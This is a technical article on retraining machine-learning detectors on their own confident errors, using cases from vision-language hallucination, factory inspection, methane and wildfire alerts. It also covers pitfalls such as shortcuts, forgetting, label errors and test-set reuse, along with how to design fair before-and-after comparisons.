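A threshold cannot change the order of the scores. If a horse scores 0.95 as a pedestrian and half the real pedestrians score less, any threshold that rejects the horse also rejects half the pedestrians. Retraining can separate the two if the detector's features distinguish them. Rejecting doubtful cases also makes more sense in a hospital, where a doctor can examine them, than in a moving car. But a threshold is easy to reverse and cannot damage what the model has learned. The spot checks also give engineers a random sample of accepted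 inputs that they could later use for retraining.

### Vision-language models that report absent objects

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture. It may answer "yes" when asked whether a photograph of beads shows a leopard. The questions can be about any object that has a name, so there is no short list of known classes, and the errors are hard to find by checking ordinary photographs.

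Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, automated the search. For each of 380 objects, a language model first wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In one version, the program used these descriptions directly to look for real photographs in a web collection of billions of images. In the other, it first generated pictures and adjusted them to minimise

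$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes}) - \log\bigl(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\bigr).$$

The first term is small when the vision-language model answers "yes", and the second is small when a separate object detector finds no such object. The program then searched for real photographs that resembled the generated pictures. It kept a photograph if the model answered "yes" and the detector's confidence was below 0.1, looked for similar photographs that caused the same error, and grouped them into clusters. Across three models this produced more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images. People checked ten images per object for one of the models and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

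Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. For each object, they used 200 of the model's false positives, with "no" as the correct answer, and 400 pictures that contained the object. They kept one whole cluster per object out of training so that the test images would not be near-copies of the training images. The first fine-tuned version used pictures from the web as positive examples. The second took the positives for some objects from Objects365, a collection in which objects are often small. The table shows percentages except in the last row, which is a score for how well the model's captions match those written by people.

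| Test | Original | Web positives | Some Objects365 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clusters, correct "no" | 0.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 |
| AMBER, questions on whether an object is present | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Recall, ImageNet | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Recall, COCO | 84.0 | 80.4 | 88.8 |
| Recall, Objects365 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| TextVQA, general questions | 57.6 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 83.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
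| COCO captions | 124.5 | 123.2 | 121.3 |

The rise from zero on held-out clusters overstates the benefit of retraining. The original model scores zero because Augustin and colleagues chose only images that it got wrong, and some of those errors depended on how the question was worded. When they asked about the false positives in 11 different ways, the unchanged model wrongly answered "yes" only 72% of the time on average, so rewording alone corrected more than a quarter of the answers.

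A separate benchmark gives a better measure. It contains 1,341 images that had also misled two stronger models, and two people confirmed that the object was absent from each. The second version of PaliGemma correctly answered "no" on 45.9% of these images, up from 26.4%, and its recall on matching images that did contain the object rose from 86.4% to 90.0%. On POPE, an older benchmark on which PaliGemma already did well, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%.

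In the first version, recall on Objects365 fell by 12.4 points even with two positive examples for every negative. This was probably because the web pictures used as positives showed each object large and in plain view. Using positives from Objects365 itself reversed the loss, but the model then corrected fewer errors on the held-out clusters.

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) generates misleading pictures instead of looking for real ones. It starts from a photograph without the object and changes the photograph's numerical representation until the model would answer "yes", with penalties for moving far from the original or towards a description of the object. An image generator then turns the result into a new picture. In one example, the stem of a banana comes to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models report a knife. For Qwen2.5-VL, the method succeeded on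 2,816 of 9,423 photographs. DASH found only 99 errors for the same model when limited to 118,000 COCO photographs, although it was designed to search a far larger collection.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the generated pictures also reduced false reports on existing benchmarks. The labels on these pictures are less certain than those on ordinary photographs, since human reviewers did not agree that the object was absent in 11% of their answers.

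Neither DASH's fine-tuning runs nor those of Wu and colleagues include a random control. For PaliGemma, the control would keep the positive examples but replace the 200 false positives per object with 200 random pictures that lack the object. The model already answers "no" to most such pictures, so in theory they would teach it little, and selection should matter more here than it did for sonar images.

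## Evidence from systems in use

In a factory, a satellite service or a fleet of cars, conditions change without anyone planning it, often in several ways at once. Labels arrive late because someone has to check each report, and many never arrive. Developers may retrain many times, so an error they fixed once can return later. Laboratory tests rarely include any of this. But engineers normally switch off the old model when they release the new one, so operational records usually can't show how many false alarms the old model would have raised on the later data.

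### Confident predictions as labels on a production line

Continuous training updates a deployed model at regular intervals on recent data, and self-training lets engineers do this without paying for labels. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) examined the danger of combining the two in industrial inspection systems. One system detected defects in the text and logos printed on popsicle sticks, and the other detected broken or cracked glass bottles. Each classifier had about 1,200 original images and reached an F1 of about 93% on those held out for validation.

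Both models did worse when tested at the factories. F1 fell to 45.8% on 356 images of sticks and to 76.6% on 455 images of bottles, all from periods when the models were performing badly. In the first factory, a damaged ink dispenser had started to smudge the prints, a defect that the training images did not contain. In the second, the lighting had changed and a new defect had appeared, an open mark in the body of the bottle. The model's predictions on bottles with this mark were almost random.

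Abbassi and colleagues calibrated the scores on validation data and then set confidence thresholds of 0.79 for the stick system and 0.58 for the bottle system. They added a second filter that rejects images too unlike the original training data. This filter describes each image by its colour histogram and 64 numbers from a network trained to compress and rebuild images. A program that has learned the usual range of these values accepts or rejects the image.

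The table divides all the images in each set by whether the prediction was right and whether the filter accepted it, in per cent.

| Images and filter | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, validation, confidence only | 87.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Sticks, production, confidence only | 65.7 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Sticks, production, both filters | 50.3 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 26.0 |
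| Bottles, validation, confidence only | 91.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Bottles, production, confidence only | 65.5 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Bottles, production, both filters | 31.4 | 5.5 | 27.3 | 35.9 |

In production, the confidence filter let through 70% of the wrong predictions on sticks and 93% of those on bottles. About 4% of the labels it accepted on validation images were wrong, compared with 20% for sticks and 32% for bottles in production. The second filter removed many of these errors but also many correct predictions. About 15% of the labels that passed both filters were still wrong.

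Abbassi and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own predictions, once with all the production images and once with only those that passed both filters. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Model | Sticks, original validation | Sticks, production | Bottles, original validation | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all predictions | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
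| Retrained on filtered predictions | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

For bottles, retraining on unchecked predictions made the model worse on both old and new images, as one would expect if wrong labels had reinforced its errors. The confidence filter alone would probably have helped little, since it accepted 96% of the bottle images, but no retraining run used it alone.

The gains from filtered retraining, 13.9 points for sticks and 2.5 for bottles, have other possible explanations. The production images used to measure them include the fine-tuning images. There was no random control to separate the benefit of filtering from that of a smaller training set. Fine-tuning may also have changed how readily the model calls a product defective, which can raise F1 just as changing the decision threshold can.

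Later results in the factories could also have improved with the original model, because the images came from unusually bad periods. Repairing the ink dispenser would restore the conditions of the original data, on which the retrained stick model scores 5.2 points lower. Abbassi and colleagues still recommend deploying it, because they expect the next images to resemble the recent ones.

This method discards probable errors, whereas a feedback round would correct them. For bottles, the filters removed most images of the new defect, so the model had little chance to learn it. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that further cycles would not solve this. A person checking the roughly 437 bottle images that passed the confidence filter would have found about 139 errors. Some would have had confidence scores only just above 0.58, but correcting the labels of the more confident ones and retraining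 on them would have directly tested this approach under a real shift.

### Reviewed false alarms from satellites

The Methane Alert and Response System, run by the United Nations Environment Programme, has a much longer record. It uses satellite instruments to find large methane leaks. A model outlines possible plumes, and analysts confirm the real ones and delete the rest. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first eleven months with this model, during which the system processed 25,024 scenes. The table gives the results for each of the three instruments.

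| Instrument | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms | Predictions not yet reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 707 | 12,469 | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 248 | 14,066 | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 121 | 2,203 | 12,371 |

Analysts deleted about ten false alarms for every plume they confirmed. The model found 73% of the known plumes, but its true recall may be lower because this figure excludes plumes that both the model and the analysts missed. About 78% of the predictions had no verdict yet, so a selected set built from this record would have to come from the other 22%, which may not be typical.

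Tests on small image tiles gave little sign of how many false alarms the models would raise on whole scenes. On the tiles, about half of which contained plumes, 80% of the pixels that a group of five models marked as plume belonged to real plumes. On 200 whole EMIT scenes, the same group found 207 of 311 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms. The training data came mostly from places with methane-emitting equipment, while whole scenes also include cities, rivers and mountains. Růžička and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a wider range of negative examples.

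The 28,738 reviewed false alarms would be an obvious source of retraining data. The published training data for EMIT has since grown from 2,950 to 7,112 tiles without plumes, and from 2,796 to 5,743 tiles with plumes. But Růžička and colleagues do not compare a retrained version with the original in operation, so we can't tell from this record what retraining on the false alarms would achieve.

The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning for the two instruments that supplied no original training data. They fine-tuned on labelled tiles from the new instrument, some with plumes and some without, mixed with the old EMIT data. The table shows results on whole scenes. The single-model figures are averages over five training runs, and the group's output is the average of five models' outputs.

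| Model | EnMAP plumes found, of 137 | EnMAP false alarms | PRISMA plumes found, of 143 | PRISMA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, original | 103 | 2,514 | 111 | 4,984 |
| One model, fine-tuned | 103 | 1,951 | 107 | 3,715 |
| Group of five, original | 102 | 1,302 | 113 | 2,881 |
| Group of five, fine-tuned | 104 | 1,115 | 106 | 2,248 |

Fine-tuning one model reduced false alarms by 22% on EnMAP and 25% on PRISMA. Averaging five models that had not been trained on data from either instrument reduced them by 48% and 42%, without any new labels. Fine-tuning the five models then removed a further 14% and 22%, but the group found seven fewer plumes on PRISMA. When the researchers fine-tuned on PRISMA data alone, the group's false alarms fell to 1,674, but it found only 103 plumes. Part of that reduction may come from the models flagging fewer plumes overall, which a higher threshold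 could also achieve.

The benefit of fine-tuning is also uncertain because the original model's false alarms on EnMAP varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1,522. The researchers had no separate validation images for the new instruments and seem to have used the test images to choose how long to train, which would favour the fine-tuned versions. In operation, they used a group of five EMIT-trained models for all three instruments.

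### Alerts from wildfire cameras

Pyronear, which has 38 cameras on 12 lookout towers in France and Spain, collects false alarms much as a feedback round does. *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) describes running a smoke detector on daytime images from these cameras and from a public network of about 130 cameras in the United States. The program saves every image that scores above 0.2, along with the images from the 15 minutes before and after. Five volunteers then mark any smoke in each image. False alarms caused by clouds, fog or reflected sunlight therefore enter the collection with the correct label.

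Saving the earlier images also captures some smoke that the detector missed. If it alerts only once a plume has grown, these images show the plume when it was smaller. They don't include fires that never trigger an alert.

The threshold of 0.2 is low, so the collection mixes confident errors with many uncertain ones. Lostanlen and colleagues kept about seven images per incident in the version used to train single-image detectors, to avoid near-duplicates. That version has 3,292 images, of which 2,934 contain smoke, so at most 358 are false alarms. Their tests compare detectors on image collections and do not measure whether the tower cameras raised fewer false alarms after retraining.

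A different system, described in *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022), sends each alert to an operator, who must confirm it before it reaches the emergency services. Its developers planned to collect more false positives and missed fires for retraining, but had not yet done so. In their evaluation, the system eventually detected every fire, though sometimes only after the smoke had grown. Recall measured per fire could therefore stay at 100% after retraining even if each alert came ten minutes later, so a before-and-after comparison needs to include time to detection.

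### Routine retraining on recent data

Engineers can also retrain on all recent data, whether or not the model was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on archived supply-chain records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, not in a live system. The shift was a real one, between training records from before February 2020 and test records from after July 2020.

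Conformal prediction gives a list of possible classes for each case instead of a single answer. Lee used the records from February to July 2020 to set the total probability that the classes on each list must reach, aiming for 90% coverage, the share of lists that contain the correct class. The method's guarantee assumes that later cases resemble those used to set this threshold. In eight classification tasks, coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. When Lee repeated the test on records from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2.0 points.

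On the three worst tasks, the entropy of the predictions also fell, so the models became more confident while their lists left out the correct class more often. An engineer who monitored only uncertainty would have thought the models were improving.

Lee then retrained the models for these three tasks every quarter. Coverage rose by 18.9 points for shipping conditions and 15.5 points for payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for sales groups. The result for shipping conditions had a p-value of 0.036 before correction for testing three tasks and 0.11 after. The gain for payment terms was not statistically significant either.

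These gains come from a single random seed. Lee's 95% interval for average coverage on the shipping task without retraining was 14.1% to 29.6% over 50 seeds. This implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between individual runs, so a difference of 18.9 points between two runs could easily be due to chance.

The choice of features may explain why retraining did so little for sales groups. Lee lists the sales document number as the main feature for both sales groups and shipping conditions, and the training and test periods shared almost no document numbers. Retraining gives the model last quarter's numbers, but the next quarter has new ones. Removing that feature might help more than adding examples, whether random ones or ones the model got wrong.

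Coverage can also rise because the lists get longer. A method that continuously adjusts the lists without retraining raised coverage by 47.5 points for shipping conditions and 71.8 points for sales groups. But the lists then included about 30% of the 45 shipping classes and 74% to 89% of the 459 sales groups, which makes them much less useful. Retrained models should therefore be compared at equal list length, much as detectors should be compared at equal recall.

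### Comparing a system before and after retraining

Even with complete labels, the number of false alarms can change because the system processes more or less data. The methane service loaded a large batch of EnMAP scenes in October 2025 and automated its access to them in November, and its false alarms rose with the number of scenes. Dividing false alarms by the number of scenes corrects for the change in volume, but not for a change in the scenes' content.

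The mix of cases can also change recall. During the same eleven months, the service did a survey of coal mines. Its model found 63.0% of known plumes from coal and 79.1% of those from oil and gas. If coal's share of plumes fell from half to a quarter after such a survey, with the rest from oil and gas, the same model's overall recall would rise from 71% to 75%. Something similar may have happened on Lee's shipping task, where, without any retraining, accuracy was 11.9 points higher in the test period than in the validation period. Lee notes that accuracy can rise when the later data contain more of the common classes.

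Regression to the mean is harder to notice. Suppose a pedestrian detector averages 10 false detections a week at each of 100 junctions, and the weekly numbers vary only by chance. In any one week, the ten worst junctions will average about 16. If engineers retrain on the errors from those ten, the same junctions will average about 10 the following week even if retraining had no effect, an apparent improvement of more than a third. Engineers who retrain after an unusually bad period, as in the inspection study, face the same problem.

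Running the old and new models on the same later data avoids all of these problems. Only one model needs to control the car or send alerts, while the other's output goes to a log. A third version could serve as the random control. Reviewers should not know which model produced a detection, and they should also label some random frames in full. A service with a backlog like the methane system's could review a random sample of each model's detections instead of waiting for labels on all of them.

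## Overfitting to the selected errors and how to test for it

After a feedback round, a pedestrian detector may correctly reject every signpost in its selected set but still raise as many false alarms as before on the next night's footage. It may have memorised the selected examples or learned a shortcut, which is a feature that marks those examples but is unrelated to people, such as one camera's colour cast. It may also have become less accurate on daylight scenes, or have learned from wrong labels, which are far more common among apparent confident errors than in the rest of the data.

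### Memorised examples

A network with millions of parameters can fit a thousand extra examples individually. It might lower one signpost's score by using the stickers on the post or the wall behind it, which no other signpost shares. Memorisation shows when errors on the selected set almost disappear but errors on fresh frames from the same cameras hardly change. This is why the DASH experiment kept whole clusters of similar pictures out of training.

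Near-duplicate video frames make memorising easier, because 120 frames of one signpost change the model's weights in almost the same way 120 times in every pass through the data. With a cap of two examples per object, a selected set of 1,000 has to cover at least 500 objects, so learning features they share does more to reduce the training loss. The best support for a cap is indirect. In drone experiments, Son and colleagues greatly improved results by spreading a fixed number of labels over more videos, but they did not test a cap on errors.

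### A colour cast as a shortcut

Suppose all the hard negatives are signposts filmed by one night camera that tints its pictures blue, and no labelled pedestrian in the training data has this tint. The rule "blue means no person" then fits every new example. A detector that learns it will give lower scores to everything the camera records, including people. At the old score threshold, false alarms will fall, but so will recall. When the engineer lowers the threshold to restore recall, the false alarms return, because the tint can't separate signposts from people when both have it. Another check is to correct the colours in some frames and run the detector again. If the signposts' scores rise, the detector was relying on the tint.

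The mark can be invisible. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 networks that turn images into numerical features. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each network's features to find one photograph of a pair given the other. Some networks were almost always right when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query. Accuracy could drop below 85% when those pictures came from the same type, because the networks partly matched pictures by camera instead of content.

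In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created such a link deliberately by recompressing a large set of training photographs with 22 different settings and tying each class to one setting with a chosen probability. As the link became stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on ordinary ones. Weak links did no noticeable harm. A round that adds only background from a new camera creates the strongest possible link, since every example from that camera has the same label.

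In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise disease in unaltered chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second hospital to the training data. They tested each model on both hospitals and recorded its worst-group accuracy, with the sick and healthy patients at each hospital as the four groups. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the size of the training set constant, the share rose to 51%.

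The hospitals had different rates of disease, so a model could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the groups for which this clue gives the right answer and fell on the others. The clue is easy to find, since a network could tell one pair of hospitals from another pair with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. For most diseases, the damage was worse when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. A selected set of false positives is an extreme case of such added data, because it contains no targets.

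The obvious remedy is to add labelled people from the same night scenes, so that the tint no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues tested a related approach, discarding healthy examples from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those models beat the one trained on a single hospital. It also worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw data away. Adding night pedestrians doesn't require discarding data, but someone has to label them.

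Random changes to the training images can also weaken a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that combining colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced their networks' sensitivity to compression and camera type. But such changes can also hide useful information, such as the colour of a traffic light.

### Forgetting the source data

Training on night images changes parameters that the detector also uses for daylight images, and may overwrite what it learned from the daylight images. If so, the detector will make more errors on the original test set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) finds that most of it occurs in the part of the detector that assigns classes, and little in the part that adjusts the boxes. A retrained detector may therefore still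 draw accurate boxes around daytime pedestrians but score them too low to report.

The usual defence is replay, which mixes source data into the retraining. *RECALL* (2026) compares robot-control models retrained with and without it, using new data on recovering from failures. The best model trained only on the new data succeeded in 28.4% of trials overall, compared with 72.4% for the corresponding model with replay. On tasks outside the new data, the success rates were 56.4% without replay and 95.6% with it. Even on the tasks that the new data covered, the model without replay succeeded in 0.4% of trials, compared with 49.2% with replay. A robot makes many decisions in a row, so small losses may add up more than they would in a detector.

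Replay can also improve performance on the new data, at least in language models. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments that mixed general text into the final stage of training while keeping the total number of steps fixed. The gain was equivalent to 1.87 times as much instruction-following data and 1.49 times as much mathematics data, but only 1.09 times as much computer code, which the general text largely excluded. If detectors behave similarly, replay should help when the source and new-domain data are similar, as with street scenes by day and night.

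Replay may still be worse than including the new data from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that language models benefited from seeing specialised data early in training, however much replay was used later. If the detector is small, an engineer can test this by training a new one from scratch on the source data and the selected set together.

### Why wrong labels collect in the selected set

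A detector might give a score of 0.95 for "person" to three image patches that annotators labeled as containing no person. The first shows a pedestrian the annotators missed, the second shows a mannequin in a shop window, and the third shows a signpost in headlight glare. Each has a loss of 3.00, so a rule that selects large losses will select all three.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, call such cases mislabelled, atypical and out-of-distribution. A mislabelled example looks like ordinary data but has the wrong label. An atypical example is rare but belongs to the same distribution as the rest. The mannequin fits this description if mannequins occasionally appear in the daylight pictures. An out-of-distribution example has the right label but lies outside that distribution. The pedestrian needs a new label, and the mannequin is a reason to collect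 more examples like it. Seedat and colleagues suggest considering out-of-distribution examples for removal as likely anomalies, but an engineer adapting a detector to night wants examples like the signpost.

Seedat and colleagues compared 13 measures of how hard an example is to learn, including loss, gradient size and the history of the model's confidence during training. They created eight kinds of hard example themselves, mostly by altering pictures or labels in two standard image collections, so they knew which examples the measures should find. The measures detected random wrong labels and unrelated images fairly easily, but were worse at detecting plausible mistakes, such as a car labelled as a truck, and atypical pictures. Each measure gives an example a single number, and they note that one cannot tell from this number which kind of hardness is present.

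*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that difficulty and label noise both raise the loss and lower the model's confidence, so discarding the examples with the largest losses also removes correctly labelled hard cases. *Late Stopping* (2023) makes the same objection to treating large losses as evidence of wrong labels.

A short calculation shows how selection concentrates wrong labels. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong. The model confidently contradicts 80 of those 100 wrong labels and 120 of the 9,900 correct ones. The selected set then has 200 examples, of which 80, or 40%, are mislabelled. A random sample of 200 would contain about two. In general, if a share *r* of the labels is wrong, and the model confidently contradicts a share *a* of the wrong labels and a share *b* of the correct ones, the mislabelled share of the selected set is

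$$\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}.$$

The mislabelled share of the selected set rises as the model improves. If a later model's confident predictions conflict with only 30 correct labels in a similar pool but still conflict with 80 wrong ones, 73% of its selected set will be mislabelled.

Real benchmarks show the same concentration. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four well-known image collections and then re-examined one detector's apparent false positives. The table gives the share that matched an error in the original labels, first for all of these false positives and then for those above a confidence threshold chosen to find label errors efficiently.

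| Collection | All apparent false positives | Confident ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 28.1% |
| COCO | 2.1% | 37.9% |
| KITTI | 1.8% | 56.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.4% | 37.1% |

The most common of these label errors were missing boxes. Others were badly placed boxes and wrong classes. The KITTI annotators left out some boxes deliberately, because they had set aside areas in which they did not label objects.

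*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports a manual review of the 200 highest-loss detections without a matching label in each of three collections. Missing labels explained 61.0% of them in COCO, 71.5% in PASCAL VOC and 97% in a commercial collection of car parts. A feedback round that took its hard negatives from the top of such a list would mostly teach the detector to ignore real objects. A milder version of this problem may explain why RetinaNet lost accuracy when Jin and colleagues retrained it on their mined examples.

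Training on high-loss examples can be worse than training on random ones. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which 10% of the labels in three image collections were wrong. The examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and a network trained on the highest-loss examples in each batch did much worse than one trained on random examples. The expanded version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022), reports similar damage with two other kinds of label noise. A selection method that also used a second model's loss was robust to all three kinds of noise.

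The sign of wrong labels in a feedback round is that the detector starts to miss real people, especially people like those the annotators overlooked. Rechecking the selected set will then turn up people labelled as background.

### Reviewing the labels

Correct labels can improve a detector more than extra images do. In the experiments on loss inspection, a detector trained on 6,227 driving images with their original labels scored 0.8 points higher in mAP than one trained on 12,454 images in which the researchers had corrupted 20% of the labels. Reviewing a selected set also takes little work, because it covers 200 examples instead of 10,000. If reviewers correct 90% of the 80 wrong labels in the earlier calculation and make no new mistakes, 8 remain, or 4% of the set. The other 72 become correctly labelled pedestrians from the new scenes, which also helps prevent the classifier from learning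 a shortcut.

Reviewers should judge each image without seeing the detector's answer. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a suggested class made them more likely to choose it, by about 7 percentage points on PASCAL VOC and 17 on kitchen objects in COCO. They found no effect on KITTI, where the classes may be easier to tell apart.

Even careful annotation misses objects. Experts found that 3.8% to 11.6% of visible objects had no label after three passes to mark objects and at least 11 opinions on the class of each. A narrower task seems to give better results. After the KITTI pedestrian review described in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts checked 200 images and found only two people who had arguably been missed.

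### Learning rate and early stopping

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A low rate keeps the retrained model closer to the original, which should limit forgetting and slow memorisation. Early stopping ends training when results on separate validation data stop improving. It can limit the harm from wrong labels, because networks tend to learn examples that agree with the rest of the data before examples that conflict with it. But a correctly labelled confident error also conflicts with what the model has learned, so stopping too soon can lose the benefit of the retraining round.

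A low learning rate and early stopping are not enough to prevent shortcuts. Compton and colleagues used both, with a learning rate one-fiftieth of that in an earlier study of the same kind of network, yet adding data from a second hospital still hurt performance in 43% of settings. They decided when to stop training using an F1 score calculated over both hospitals together, so a model could score well while relying on the hospital as a clue. For the night detector, the validation data should include people and background from both day and night, and the engineer should check recall for each camera separately.

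### A test with three arms

To find out whether a round helped, the engineer can compare three versions of the model, like the arms of a medical trial:

- Selected errors: retrain on the source data and the selected set.
- Random control: the same run with an equal number of randomly drawn examples.
- Longer training only: continue on the source data for the same number of steps.

The selected-error and random-control arms need the same cap per scene, the same label review and the same number of added night pedestrians. All three arms should use the same learning rate and image changes. Comparing the selected-error arm with longer training then shows whether the retraining round helped, and comparing it with the random control shows whether choosing errors helped.

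Four test sets help identify what went wrong: the selected cases, fresh data from the same new domain, data from a different new domain such as rain, and the original test set. The table shows how each outcome would typically change false alarms, compared with longer training. The selected cases contain no people, so the engineer tests them at the old threshold. The other three columns assume equal recall.

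| Outcome | Selected cases | Same new domain | Different new domain | Original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful correction | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer or unchanged | Unchanged |
| Memorisation | Far fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shortcut from a camera's tint | Far fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forgetting | Fewer | Fewer or unchanged | Varies | More |
| Wrong labels | Fewer, by the recorded labels | More | Varies | More or unchanged |

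Memorisation and the tint produce the same row, but they can be told apart by testing at the old threshold on fresh footage from the same camera. The tint lowers both false alarms and recall there, while memorisation changes neither. A real retraining round can have several of these outcomes at once.

Matching recall by adjusting each model's threshold requires enough people in the test. With 400 people, a measured recall of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The engineer should also report each model's results at a threshold chosen beforehand on validation data, since a deployed system will use a threshold set in advance.

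Missing labels in the test set can reverse the result. If the annotators overlooked distant pedestrians, a model that finds them appears to raise false alarms, and a model that has learned to ignore them appears to improve. When Penquitt and colleagues replaced the labels on KITTI, the average precision of one detector trained on KITTI fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while that of a general-purpose detector rose from 29.2 to 39.4, which reversed their ranking. Model rankings on the other three datasets changed much less. Reviewers should therefore check the apparent false alarms from every arm without knowing which arm produced them.

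Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the difference between two arms has a standard deviation of *s* across seeds, the 95% interval for the average difference, counting only seed variation, is ±2.5*s* with three seeds, ±1.2*s* with five and ±0.7*s* with ten.

### How many images the test needs

Suppose longer training leaves false alarms on 2.0% of images, and the engineer wants to be able to detect a reduction to 1.5%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each arm has its own test images, the number needed per arm is

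$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ = 0.015 and $p_2$ = 0.020. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The result is about 10,800 independent images per arm, on which the two models would raise false alarms in about 162 and 216 images.

Testing both models on the same images usually takes fewer images than testing each on a separate set. Suppose 1.0% of images cause a false alarm in both models, 1.0% in one model alone, and 0.5% in the other alone. Only the last two groups, 1.5% of the images, help to distinguish the models. A paired test would then need about 4,700 images in total.

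Testing whether selecting errors helped may take many more images than testing whether the retraining round helped, because retraining on random examples will probably bring some of the same benefit. If the false alarm rate falls to 1.7% with random examples and 1.5% with selected ones, detecting the difference takes about 61,800 images per arm.

Successive video frames are correlated, so the engineer needs more of them to get the same precision as with independent images. If each scene contributes *m* frames and the correlation between outcomes within a scene is ρ, the engineer must multiply the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 30 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.8, so the engineer needs about 73,400 frames from roughly 2,450 scenes instead of 10,800 independent images. Taking one frame from each of 10,800 scenes would give the same precision with far less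 labelling, but would require footage from many more places.

### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the original detector raises false alarms on 200 of 10,000 test images, and the engineer corrects those 200 and adds them to the training data. A model that only memorises them will raise no false alarms on the test set, but its false-alarm rate on new footage will still be 2.0%.

Removing the 200 images doesn't fix the test. The original detector made no false alarms on the other 9,800 by definition, so a retrained model can't beat it on them, even if the retrained model is much better on new footage. Other frames from the same scenes are also unsuitable for testing, because they show the same signposts.

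Using a test set to choose between models can bias its results even if none of its images enter training. Suppose the engineer trains 20 versions of the detector, all with a true false-alarm rate of 2.0%, and keeps the one that does best on 10,800 images. If their results vary independently, chance alone will give the best version a measured rate of about 1.75%. That difference of 0.25 percentage points is half the improvement the test was meant to detect. (Models tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, so the actual effect would be smaller.) The engineer should therefore use validation data for decisions about thresholds, stopping times and the next round of selection, and run the final test only after making them. The test images can then be added to the training data, but the next round will need a new test set from scenes that no earlier round has used.
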